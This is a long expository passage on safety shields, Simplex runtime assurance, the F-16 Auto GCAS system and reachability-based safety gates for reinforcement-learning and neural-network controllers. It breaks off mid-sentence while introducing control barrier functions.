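An agent that has adapted to a shield performs worse if someone later removes it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained agents on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which a snake must eat apples without running into its opponent or itself. In 1,000 test games without a shield, an agent trained without one won 870, while an agent trained under a strict shield won only 698. With a shield in place during the test, they won 913 and 906 respectively. Penalising the shield-trained agent for every action the shield blocked raised its unshielded wins from 698 to 776, still well below the 870 won by the agent that had learned from its own collisions.

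### Continuous motion

The game needs a finite list of states, but positions and speeds vary continuously. Designers therefore divide the range of each quantity into intervals and treat each combination of intervals, called a cell, as one state. The number of cells grows quickly as the intervals shrink. Brorholt and colleagues studied a bouncing ball that a player must keep in motion by hitting it, with a state made up of height and velocity. Intervals of 0.02 give 900,000 cells, and intervals of 0.01 give 3.6 million. For a system with three quantities, halving the intervals multiplies the number of cells by eight.

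Solving the game requires a list, for every cell and action, of the cells the ball could reach by the next decision. JuliaReach computes an over-approximation of this list. The resulting shield was safe by construction but took 41 hours to compute. When the researchers doubled JuliaReach's time step to reduce computation, it ran for more than 24 hours and then classed the starting state as unsafe.

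Their own method simulates the ball from a few evenly spaced points in each cell and records where it ends up. With 16 points per cell, the program finished in 19 minutes. But a few simulations can miss an outcome, so the recorded list is an *under*-approximation and the proof of safety no longer holds. With 0.02 intervals and 4 points per cell, the researchers found an unsafe run. With 16 points they found none in a million episodes, even though the agent acted at random to challenge the shield more often. At 99% confidence, that result puts the failure rate below about five in a million. This is strong evidence for one random agent in one simulator, but a different agent might steer the ball towards gaps in the shield more often.

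### Shields that permit some risk

The shields above ignore how likely each outcome in the model is. If a robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping off a ledge whichever way it moves, the opponent in the game can always choose the slip, so no state counts as safe. Probabilistic shields take likelihood into account. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines an action's risk as the probability of breaking the rule if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is within a threshold such as 5%. If no action qualifies, it allows the least risky one, however dangerous that is.

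A 5% threshold of this kind doesn't limit the total risk to 5%. Suppose a robot comes to ten shortcuts in a row, each with a 4% chance of a fall. Each shortcut passes the test, because the calculation assumes the robot will avoid all later ones. If it takes all ten, its chance of falling is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. Knight Capital's losses built up similarly, through four million trades of ordinary size.

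Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, measured how far common probabilistic shields miss their targets. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action.) They tested a "δ-shield", which blocks an action if it is riskier than the safest available action by more than a set margin. In a power-management task with a limit of 1%, one agent still failed with a probability of 47.9%, exactly as it did with no shield. The results for a reward-seeking delivery drone with a limit of 20% were:

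| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Zero-risk shield | 0% | 20.7% |
| δ-shield | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield from Heck and colleagues | 20.0% | 65.6% |

They also proved that when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 100%, no shield can both enforce it on every agent and avoid interfering with agents that already meet it. Imagine that a coin toss sends an agent to room 1 or room 2, that each room has a safe button and a fatal one, and that the limit on the probability of death is 50%. An agent that would press the fatal button in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but an agent that would press it in both always dies. When an agent in room 1 is about to press the fatal button, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in room 2. Blocking the button in either room therefore interferes with an acceptable agent,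 while blocking it in neither permits certain death. This problem does not arise at a limit of zero, because the shield can block the fatal button in both rooms.

A shield can still keep to the limit by deciding in advance where to permit the risk, for instance only in room 1. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of an agent's decisions. They check the decisions one at a time and permit each only if even the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. In most of their tasks, the shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 rounds, although the drone in the table needed more. They can also update the shield while the agent is operating, but only between episodes. If they updated it after every step, the shield could permit the fatal button in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would again exceed the limit.

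*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead has the agent commit in advance to how it will divide its risk. The shield keeps a budget, the probability of failure still allowed. With each action, the agent must state how much budget it wants in each possible next state, and the average over those states may not exceed its current budget. Before the coin toss, an agent with a budget of 50% can ask for 100% in room 1 and 0% in room 2, or the reverse, but not 100% in both. The shield therefore allows both of the acceptable agents and blocks the fatal one. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because the agent has also declared its budget for the room it never enters.

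### Learning the model from data

The budget calculation needs probabilities, which are usually unknown. Observed frequencies can be misleading, since a robot that has not slipped in 100 trials may still have some chance of slipping. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use a range for each probability and calculate the budget with the worst values in the range. For a single probability at 95% confidence, their formula gives a range of 0 to 3.6% after 100 trials without a slip, and 0 to 0.02% after 20,000. A real shield involves many probabilities at once, so each range has to be wider to keep the overall confidence at 95%. The guarantee is then that, with 95% confidence, the probability of breaking the rule is within the limit.

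In the experiments, which included versions of Pac-Man and a media-streaming task, shields based on plain frequencies often exceeded the limit when there were few or a moderate number of samples. The shields based on ranges stayed within it, though each measurement used only 15 test episodes. Staying within the limit reduced the agent's reward when data was scarce. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more data, rewards came close to those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

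The method needs samples of every action in every state, including dangerous ones, so the researchers collected them in a simulator. It also needs a person to decide what belongs in the disturbance set. Samples can narrow the probabilities, but no number of them can prove that an outcome never happens, so the user has to supply either a list of the possible outcomes or a lower bound on the probability of any possible outcome.

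### Calculating during operation

All of these shields except the updated ones require calculations for every state in advance, including states the agent will never visit. An online shield checks only the states the agent could reach soon. In a two-snake version of the game Snake, the agent makes a decision only at crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the online shield of Könighofer and colleagues calculates where both snakes might be when the agent's snake reaches the next crossing, and how likely each available turn is to end in a collision within a fixed number of steps.

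The online shield always took less than a second to look up to 17 steps ahead. At 20 steps, its slowest calculations took about 3 seconds, and the time grew exponentially from there. An earlier offline shield for a similar map took about 6 hours for a horizon of 10 steps. With an online shield that looked 15 steps ahead, a simple learning agent never lost a training game to a collision. It won 96 of 100 test games with the shield still in place, while an agent without a shield won 54.

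The guarantee covers only the steps up to the horizon. A 15-step calculation in Snake may end with the snake in a dead end where every move at step 16 leads to a crash, whereas the cart's 2.5-second calculation is valid indefinitely because it ends with the cart standing still. The method also has no upper limit on its computing time, so Könighofer and colleagues recommend it only where the agent can wait for an answer. A strict setting can reduce reward. When the shield blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk, the snake passed up apples near its opponent and sometimes lost the race to eat them.

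### Rules that change

A robot in an unfamiliar building discovers obstacles as it moves, and each new obstacle adds a safety rule. Recomputing the shield after every discovery is slow. Preparing shields in advance for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because if the robot's surroundings form a grid of 400 cells, each with or without an obstacle, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

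*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead prepares one shield per cell, 400 in all, and combines the relevant ones when obstacles appear. The combination first keeps only the actions that every relevant shield allows. Those actions can still lead to a dead end, as in the narrow version of the water tank. At level 1, a shield against running dry allows only opening the valve, and a shield against overflow allows only closing it, so no action is left. At level 2, both shields allow closing the valve, but that could lead to level 1. The program therefore has to remove dead ends again after combining the shields. This is faster than starting from scratch because the separate shields have already excluded most actions.

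In simulation, the preparation took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how fine the grid was. Updating the shield took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than full recomputation. Each step of the model covers only 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would often have to stop and wait for the update.

The robot also needs protection from obstacles it has not seen yet. Corsi and colleagues treat everything beyond its field of view as a wall, so each shield keeps the robot within the area it can already see. After a step, the robot switches to a new shield only if that shield has a safe action for its current position. Otherwise it keeps the old one, which remains valid because the area it covers has not changed. This argument requires obstacles to stand still, so it doesn't cover a corridor with people in it. In some simulations, the shield's caution also left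 the robot stuck.

### The work of writing a model

Pranger and Könighofer report that reinforcement-learning researchers have rarely used shields, even though the theory is well developed. One reason is that Tempest, the only tool they know of that computes shields for probabilistic environments, ran from the command line and produced a table that users had to connect to their own programs. Their new library, TempestPy, lets users build a shield in a few lines of Python and attach it to standard training software. Users who distrust the probabilities in a model can replace them with an adversary's choices, which makes the guarantee worst-case again.

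Whoever builds a shield still has to supply the model. TempestPy generates models automatically for a collection of small grid worlds, where the program that runs the world already defines every possible move. For anything else, someone has to decide which features matter for safety, describe how they change in a specialised modelling language, and write the code that translates the agent's observations into the model's states. If that code places the robot in the wrong cell, the shield will apply the rules for that cell instead of the robot's actual one. Alshiekh and colleagues consider a model unavoidable when an action's safety depends on circumstances, because nobody can block an unsafe action in advance without a way to tell when it is unsafe.

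## Backup controllers that take over from an untrusted one

A shield needs a model that lists what every action could lead to in every state, and few engineers have such a model of an aircraft or a car. But they often have a simple controller they trust, such as one that brakes or levels the wings. In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted controller while the machine is operating and switches to the trusted one when safety requires it.

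The classic design is the Simplex architecture, described in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017). An "advanced" controller, perhaps a neural network, performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup, called the "baseline" controller, performs less well but is certified to keep the machine safe. A monitor, also certified, checks the machine's state at regular intervals and switches control to the backup when danger is imminent.

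### When to hand over

In each control cycle, the monitor reads the sensors and works out which states the machine could reach before the next reading. If the backup could recover from all of them, the untrusted controller's command goes through to the motors. Otherwise the backup takes over.

Consider again the warehouse cart that rolls towards a wall at 2 m/s, with a check every half second and brakes that slow it by at least 1 m/s². The gate in that example read the agent's proposed command, which was to roll on at the same speed, and required 3 m of clear floor. A basic Simplex monitor reads only the state, so it has to allow for the worst command the agent could send. Suppose the motor can speed the cart up by at most 1 m/s². After half a second at full power, the cart has covered 1.125 m and is moving at 2.5 m/s, from which it needs another 3.125 m to stop. The backup must therefore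 take over if there is less than 4.25 m ahead. In general, the distance is:

> *d* = *vT* + ½*AT*² + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*b*)

Here *v* is the speed, *T* the time between checks, *A* the strongest acceleration the motor can produce, and *b* the weakest braking. With a check every tenth of a second, the cart would need only 2.41 m.

The monitor must check whether the backup could recover from the state the next action would lead to, as well as from the present state. At 2.2 m from the wall, the cart can still stop, but half a second later it can't, and an alarm raised then would be too late.

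Phan and colleagues' general rule has two conditions. Every state the machine could reach before the next check must be safe, and the backup must be able to recover from every state the machine could be in at that check. A cart that meets the second condition always meets the first, because it can't pass through the wall. A drone could clip a branch and be back in open air by the next check, so drones need both conditions.

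### Why the monitor can ignore how the controller works

The formula for the cart depends on the motor's limits but not on the software that commands the motor. The calculation already covers full power towards the wall, which is the worst command that a bug, a badly trained network or an intruder could give. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the monitor therefore does not become harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the check when they change the controller.

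This approach is attractive in aviation, where developers of passenger aircraft must address any dangerous failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't show that a large neural network fails so rarely. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller. If the cart's agent keeps driving at walls, the backup will keep stopping it, and the cart will be safe but deliver nothing.

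The aviation standard ASTM F3269 is a recommended practice based on the same idea. ASTM International first published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and extended it in 2021 to aircraft systems more generally. Developers who follow it surround a function that is too complex to certify in the usual way with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They must develop those surrounding parts with rigor that matches the hazard, but they can develop the complex function less rigorously.

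### One cycle on real hardware

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex system around a neural network that balances a rod upright on a motorised arm. Every 4 milliseconds, a control program measures the angles of the rod and arm, sends the state to the network and collects a motor command. A monitor runs every 2 milliseconds and calculates an "instability index":

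> *x*ᵀ*Px*

The vector *x* holds the two angles and their rates of change. The researchers chose the matrix *P* so that the backup can recover from any state with an index below 1. The backup takes over the motor when the index reaches 1 or when the network has not delivered a fresh command. The network regains control only once the index falls below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers could alternate rapidly.

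The network and the monitor share a chip, but a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual ones, separates them, so a crash on the network's side can't stop the monitor. In 10,000 measurements, the slowest exchange with the network took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit. When someone pushed the rod hard, the network made the disturbance worse, and the monitor switched to the backup controller, which steadied the rod.

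This monitor breaks the switching rule, however, because it checks the current state and not the worst state reachable before the next check. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee would require predicting one step ahead. They left this out because computing time was limited, their estimate of the recoverable region is cautious, and the backup never lost control of the rod in their experiments. They also simulated the backup from many points on the region's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it always recovered the rod. These results are decent evidence for one laboratory pendulum, but they don't bound what a bad enough command could do between two checks.

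### Keeping a checked plan in reserve

Simplex requires a backup that somebody has proved safe. For machines whose equations of motion are nonlinear, there is no direct method for building one, according to Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning machines under computer control.) In their variant, the backup can be wrong, because the monitor checks each of its plans before relying on it. A cycle has four steps:

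1. The untrusted controller proposes one command.
2. The backup adds a series of commands to follow it, which together make a plan.
3. The monitor simulates the plan from the current state. It accepts the plan only if the machine stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command were repeated forever.
4. An accepted plan replaces the one in storage. If the plan fails, or if the check takes too long, the old plan stays. The machine then carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command from storage.

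The cart's plan might be to keep rolling for half a second, brake until it stops, and then stay there. If the monitor rejects the next plan, the cart carries out the rest of the previous one, which is to brake and stay stopped.

The proof of safety is short and uses the stored plan's safety as its invariant. If the stored plan is permanently safe from the current state, then after its first command runs, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The monitor only replaces it with another permanently safe plan. So a machine that starts with such a plan always has one, whatever the two controllers produce. A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this proof, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second result. The untrusted controller keeps full control if all of its commands are recoverable, the backup finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts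 every safe plan.

The first test simulated robots that started on a circle of radius 10 and had to swap sides without coming within 1.7 of each other. With seven robots, the backup at one point proposed a plan in which two robots' paths crossed. The monitor rejected it and steered all seven to safety with the stored plan. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected 10 plans. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724.

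The proof assumes that the monitor accepts only plans that keep the robots safe permanently, but the check in this test has a gap. It accepts a plan if the robots stay at least 1.7 apart while the commands run and end up on straight paths that never cross. Two robots travelling in the same direction on parallel paths 0.5 apart can meet both conditions, yet the faster one may later pass the slower one at a distance of only 0.5. The gap did no harm in these runs.

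The second test used simulated F-16 fighters that all flew towards the centre of a circle. The backup was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Most analysis of that system has covered encounters between two aircraft. The monitor's limit was 1,500 ft, three times the distance that counts as a near collision.

| Aircraft | Smallest distance with the networks alone | Smallest distance with Black-Box Simplex |
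|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but forced wide detours. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft fly closer to their intended paths because it intervened only as much as the limit required. With 15 aircraft, the traffic settled into a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

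These F-16 simulations contained no wind or measurement error, and a real monitor would need to allow for both by calculating all the states a plan could lead to. Mehmood and colleagues did this for the seven robots in about 2 milliseconds. Computing time is a bigger obstacle for the aircraft. A laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so in the two seconds between decisions it could simulate 110 seconds of flight for one aircraft, but only about 7 seconds each for 15 if it simulated them one after another. Missing the deadline would not cause a collision, because the aircraft would continue with the stored plan, but the aircraft would rarely follow the untrusted controller.

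### The F-16's ground collision system

Real F-16s carry a backup controller, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that takes over from a human pilot. The Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, developed it to prevent pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground, for instance after passing out in a hard turn. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to the laboratory's article *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

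The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain and continually predicts the path it would follow if an automatic recovery began now. In a recovery, the aircraft rolls abruptly upright, then pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity, until it is clear of the ground. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the autopilot starts the recovery the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The defence publisher Janes reports that the system prompts the pilot to act before taking over, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path.

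Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots (about 206 metres per second) and needs two seconds to roll upright. It loses about 290 m during the roll and, if its speed stays constant, about another 310 m during the pull-up. The recovery must therefore start at least 600 m, or roughly 2,000 ft, above flat ground. The same aircraft in level flight at 200 m needs no recovery.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a system that reacted to low altitude alone would interfere with every low-level flight. Pilots at first resisted Auto GCAS because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to a profile from the Service to America Medals, an award for US federal employees. The trigger limits nuisance activations by waiting until the automatic recovery would only just clear the ground, so the system doesn't act if the pilot pulls up sooner. Waiting this long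 means the recovery has to work the first time, which requires an accurate map, position and predicted path.

In tests that ended in 2010, Auto GCAS performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. If real emergencies resemble the tests, the failure rate is below about 0.2% per pull-up, at 95% confidence. That limit is far above one in a billion, but Auto GCAS acts only when the aircraft would otherwise be likely to crash, so even an imperfect backup is a large improvement.

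Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue over Arizona in May 2016. A student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from above 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds. The instructor, in another aircraft, radioed three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 ft above the ground.

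The automatic ground collision avoidance system entered service on F-16s in 2014 and had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft as of a rescue in July 2020, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Later counts are higher. The US Air Force is still upgrading the F-16 version, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). On 2 December 2026, the Israeli newspaper Maariv reported in *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* that a contract worth tens of millions of dollars would put a system of this kind on Israel's F-16s.

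### When no resting state is safe for long

Unlike a parked cart, an aircraft in a holding circle is safe only while its fuel lasts. A backup controller that circles therefore only delays the danger, and Mehmood and colleagues describe circling as a way to gain time for humans to intervene.

Phan and colleagues deal with a similar problem in a simulated rover that must never run out of power. Stopping doesn't help a rover with an empty battery, so the backup for its route planner sends it back to the last charging station it visited. The rover therefore has to turn round while it still has enough energy for the trip. Suppose it has used *E* units since the station and the return trip costs no more than the outward one. If it can use up to *e* units before the next check, it may carry on only if its remaining charge *C* satisfies:

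> *C* − *e* ≥ *E* + *e*

A rover may continue for another period only if the charge it will have left afterward is enough to return from wherever it is by then. Suppose returning takes as much charge as the rover has used so far. If it has 55 units left, has used 45, and can use up to 5 more per period, it may continue for one period. If it uses all 5, it has 50 left at the next check and needs 50 to return, so it must turn back.

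The calculation assumes that the return trip uses no more energy than the outward one, but the rover's untrusted steering controller might make it wander. A second backup controller, for steering, keeps the rover within the energy budget. When the planner switches to its backup, the steering must switch too, or the rover could run out of power on the way home even though the planner's monitor acted in time. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching. A designer who protects each component separately can easily miss the need for it.

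### Backups outside their tested conditions

Nesti and colleagues also built a rover that uses a neural network to drive along a corridor. The rover's monitor measures distances with a lidar, a sensor that uses laser pulses. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the backup limits its speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops it until a human approves a restart. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

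The team set the speed limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the smooth floor. They checked the zones in front of the rover at its top speed of about 3 m/s. A wetter or dustier floor would need new tests, just as spilled oil invalidated the cart's 3 m figure.

The argument for the side zones is weaker. The corridor was only about two metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many needless stops. Nesti and colleagues argue that smaller ones are enough because the neural network can't command more than 1 m/s. That makes safety depend on a property of the untrusted controller, which Simplex is supposed to avoid. Another experiment simulated an attack that doubled the network's output to 2 m/s. The rover swerved more and the monitor repeatedly limited its speed, but it finished the 20-metre course without a safety stop. Because the attack removed the assumption behind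 the side zones, this single successful run is some evidence for the design but doesn't confirm it.

### Obstacles that the controller misses

A monitor can't respond to an obstacle that its sensors don't detect. Perception Simplex, an earlier design for self-driving cars, therefore adds a simple lidar-based detector alongside the car's neural network. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if:

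> *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection program. With made-up values of *k* = 0.02 and *b* = 0.1 m, the detector would find any obstacle at least half a metre high within 20 m. A car that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop in that distance from about 50 km/h, but reaction time makes its top safe speed a little lower. For obstacles 30 cm high, the detection distance falls to 10 m, and the car can stop in that distance from about 36 km/h, again before including reaction time.

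The simple detector has no information about lanes, so the car brakes for obstacles it would have passed safely. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this unnecessary braking by letting the safety layer and the neural network's side exchange information. When the safety layer rejects an action, it first sends the obstacle's position to the neural network's side and requests a new plan. It brakes only if that plan also fails the same check. This doesn't reduce safety as long as the check is sound and there is still time to brake.

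The safety layer also uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are, although safety standards normally forbid information from flowing in this direction. With that estimate, it brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues prove that the safety layer may use an output of the neural network if that output neither feeds into nor depends on the obstacle detection being guarded. They prohibit using output from an earlier stage that feeds the network's obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

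The lane link was tested in a driving simulator by making the neural network ignore a parked obstacle, with ten runs per design. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unprotected network crashed every time, and both safety designs stopped every time. When it was in a neighbouring lane, no car crashed. The unprotected network finished the route in all ten runs, Synergistic Simplex, which uses the lane link, in seven, and Perception Simplex in one. Synergistic Simplex took about 15 seconds in its successful runs, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected network.

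The network in that simulator couldn't accept new constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately in a different simulator. The car completed its route without an emergency stop in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both parts together in one car. The guarantee also assumes stationary obstacles, working sensors and brakes, and correct lane detection.

The formulas from Bansal and colleagues show that assuming correct lanes adds risk when lane and obstacle detection fail together, although they argue that it adds none because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that a lane fault alone causes a crash 10% of the time, that an unguarded obstacle fault does so 50% of the time, and that a lane fault misleads the safety layer 40% of the time. With both faults present, the chance of a crash is 10% under Perception Simplex, 28% under Synergistic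 Simplex and 55% with no safety layer.

How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. The paper uses "independent" to mean that neither output feeds into the other. But in the experiment, the same neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once.

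## Computing every state a robot or vehicle could reach

A Simplex monitor has to work out every state the machine could reach before the next check. For the cart this takes one formula, because the cart moves along a line and full power towards the wall is obviously the worst command. For a drone in gusty wind or a car among other drivers, nobody can identify the worst case just by looking, so a program has to calculate the whole set of states that could follow, called the reachable set.

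### Enclosing every outcome in a simple shape

Reachable sets usually have complicated outlines, and for most machines no program can compute them exactly. Engineers instead compute a simpler shape that contains the whole reachable set, called an over-approximation. If this shape doesn't overlap the danger zone, neither does the reachable set. If it does overlap, the gate has to refuse the action, even though the machine may never be able to reach the states in the overlap. A looser shape can therefore make the gate refuse more safe actions, but it doesn't make the gate allow unsafe ones.

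The simplest shape is a box, with a lowest and a highest value for each quantity. Suppose a robot's sensors place it between 0 and 0.1 m along a corridor, moving at 1.9 to 2.1 m/s, and bumps in the floor can speed it up or slow it down by up to 0.2 m/s². After half a second, it can have reached at most 0.1 + 2.1 × 0.5 + ½ × 0.2 × 0.5² = 1.175 m. Working out the other limits in the same way, and repeating the step, gives:

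| Time | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 to 0.1 m | 1.9 to 2.1 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 0.925 to 1.175 m | 1.8 to 2.2 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.8 to 2.3 m | 1.7 to 2.3 m/s |
| 2 s | 3.4 to 4.7 m | 1.5 to 2.5 m/s |

If a staircase starts 5 m along the corridor, the robot can't reach it within two seconds, however the bumps affect it. Proving this takes a few multiplications, whereas simulating individual runs could never cover every combination of bumps.

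Boxes work less well for anything that turns. Suppose a program encloses the possible states in an upright square, and the motion rotates them by 45 degrees. The smallest upright square that holds the rotated one has sides 1.41 times as long. After eight such steps, the true set is back where it started, but the program's square is 16 times as wide. Shapes that can tilt avoid much of this growth. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) mentions methods that use ellipsoids and polytopes (solids with flat faces). These methods can handle many quantities at once, but mainly for machines whose equations of motion are linear.

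### Working backwards from the danger zone

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability starts from the danger zone and finds every state from which the disturbance could force the machine into it, however well the controller responds. In the tutorial's example of two aircraft, the danger zone is every arrangement with the aircraft within five miles of each other, and the second aircraft's steering is the disturbance. The first aircraft has to avoid the larger set of arrangements from which the second could force them that close.

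The program gives each state *x* a value *V*(*x*), which is the closest the machine will come to the danger zone if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst. If the value is zero or negative, the disturbance can force the machine in. At the start of the calculation, *V* is simply the present distance to the danger zone, with a minus sign inside it. The program then lengthens the horizon by one short step Δ*t* at a time:

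> *V*ₙₑ𝓌(*x*) = *V*(*x*) + Δ*t* × min(0, *H*(*x*))
>
> *H*(*x*) = max over *a* of [min over *w* of ∇*V*(*x*) · *f*(*x*, *a*, *w*)]

The function *f* gives the rate at which the state changes under action *a* and disturbance *w*, and ∇*V* is the slope of *V*. So *H* is the rate at which *V* changes under the controller's best action and the most harmful disturbance in response. The "min(0, …)" stops the value from rising again, because a machine can't undo a collision by moving away. As the steps shrink towards zero, the rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which gives the method its name.

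Like the move of LaValle's spiteful opponent, the disturbance in this calculation can depend on the controller's choice. Real wind doesn't react to the controls, but for anything the controller does, some sequence of gusts is the worst, and this assumption ensures that the calculation covers it.

For the cart, suppose the brakes deliver exactly 1 m/s² and a sloping floor can accelerate it towards the wall by up to 0.2 m/s². The best action is full braking, which leaves a net deceleration of 0.8 m/s² in the worst case. The cart is therefore unsafe if it is less than *v*²/1.6 metres from the wall. At 2 m/s that is 2.5 m, compared with 2 m on a level floor. As in the discrete games behind shields, the solution includes the fallback. At the edge of the unsafe set, the gate applies the action that maximises *H*, and further out the agent can take any action.

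### The cost of a grid

A computer usually stores *V* on a grid and updates every grid point at every step. Each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of points. The figures in the table are based on 100 points per quantity, 8 bytes per point, and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

| Quantities in the state | Example | Grid points | Memory | Time for one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
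| 2 | Cart: distance and speed | 10,000 | 80 kB | 10 microseconds |
| 3 | Car at fixed speed: position and heading | 1 million | 8 MB | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | Simplified acrobatic quadrotor | 1 trillion | 8 TB | 17 minutes |
| 10 | Quadrotor near hover | 10²⁰ | 800 million TB | 3,200 years |

A full calculation takes many steps, so the direct method stops being practical at around five or six quantities.

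Some machines have models that split into parts a computer can solve separately. If a ten-quantity model splits into groups of four, four and two, the grids need about 200 million points in total instead of 10²⁰. Bansal and colleagues' 2017 tutorial reports exact results of this kind for a ten-quantity quadrotor. When a model doesn't split cleanly, engineers can treat the quantities they leave out as extra disturbances. The result is still conservative, but the unsafe set grows.

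FaSTrack, another option, plans with a simple model and uses reachability in advance to bound how far the real machine could stray from the plan. The planner then keeps at least that distance from obstacles. Faster hardware also helps. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a real-time solver that runs on a graphics processor.

The tutorial also describes an experiment in which a quadrotor learned to fly by trial and error behind a gate of this kind. The gate modeled the aircraft as a point mass and intervened when the quadrotor neared the unsafe set or when new measurements reduced confidence in the model. The quadrotor didn't crash, and it retreated when the researchers introduced a strong disturbance. A cart with a similar check might detect that it was braking badly on spilled oil, though perhaps too late to stop.

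### Neural networks instead of grids

A neural network can store an approximate *V* without a grid. DeepReach, which many newer methods build on, trains a network to estimate *V* from a state and a time. The training program measures how much the network's values violate the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at random states, then adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the residual. According to *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), DeepReach can handle larger systems than grids can, but it still has trouble with high-dimensional systems that have complex dynamics and constraints.

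A small average residual doesn't make the learned values a worst-case bound. *ConDR* (2026) notes that the values are exact only in the limit where the residual is zero everywhere. A positive residual pushes the values too high, so the network can label an unsafe state as safe. The paper's method trains the network towards values that are too low, which makes the unsafe set too large. These errors are safer for a gate, but training only encourages them at the states it samples. A worst-case guarantee would still require a proof that the values are low enough everywhere.

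*Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) tries to supply such a proof. It translates the trained network into a system of constraints and has a solver search for any state that violates the safety condition. If the solver shows that none exists, the guarantee again covers the worst case for the model it checked. This search can become very slow for large networks.

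In *From Global to Local*, Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026) provide only a probabilistic certificate of safety. They use random samples to certify a cautious safe region in advance, then refine it near the machine during operation. With this method, drones in simulated races reached their goals safely more often. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports accurate values and safe control under disturbances, both in simulation and on real robots. Those trials are good evidence that the method works, but they can't rule out errors in untested states.

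### Changing a command as little as possible

A gate that leaves the agent alone until the last moment and then applies full braking makes for an uncomfortable ride. Control barrier functions give smoother corrections. The designer chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive while the machine can still avoid danger and zero at the edge. The gate then enforces an inequality at every moment:

> d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

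Here *α* is a positive constant, and the margin *h* may shrink at a rate of at most *αh*. With *α* = 1 per second, a margin of 2 m may shrink at up to 2 m/s, and a margin of 0.5 m at up to 0.5 m/s. The margin can approach zero but never become negative.

Many commands may satisfy the inequality, so the gate solves a small optimisation problem to find the one closest to the agent's:

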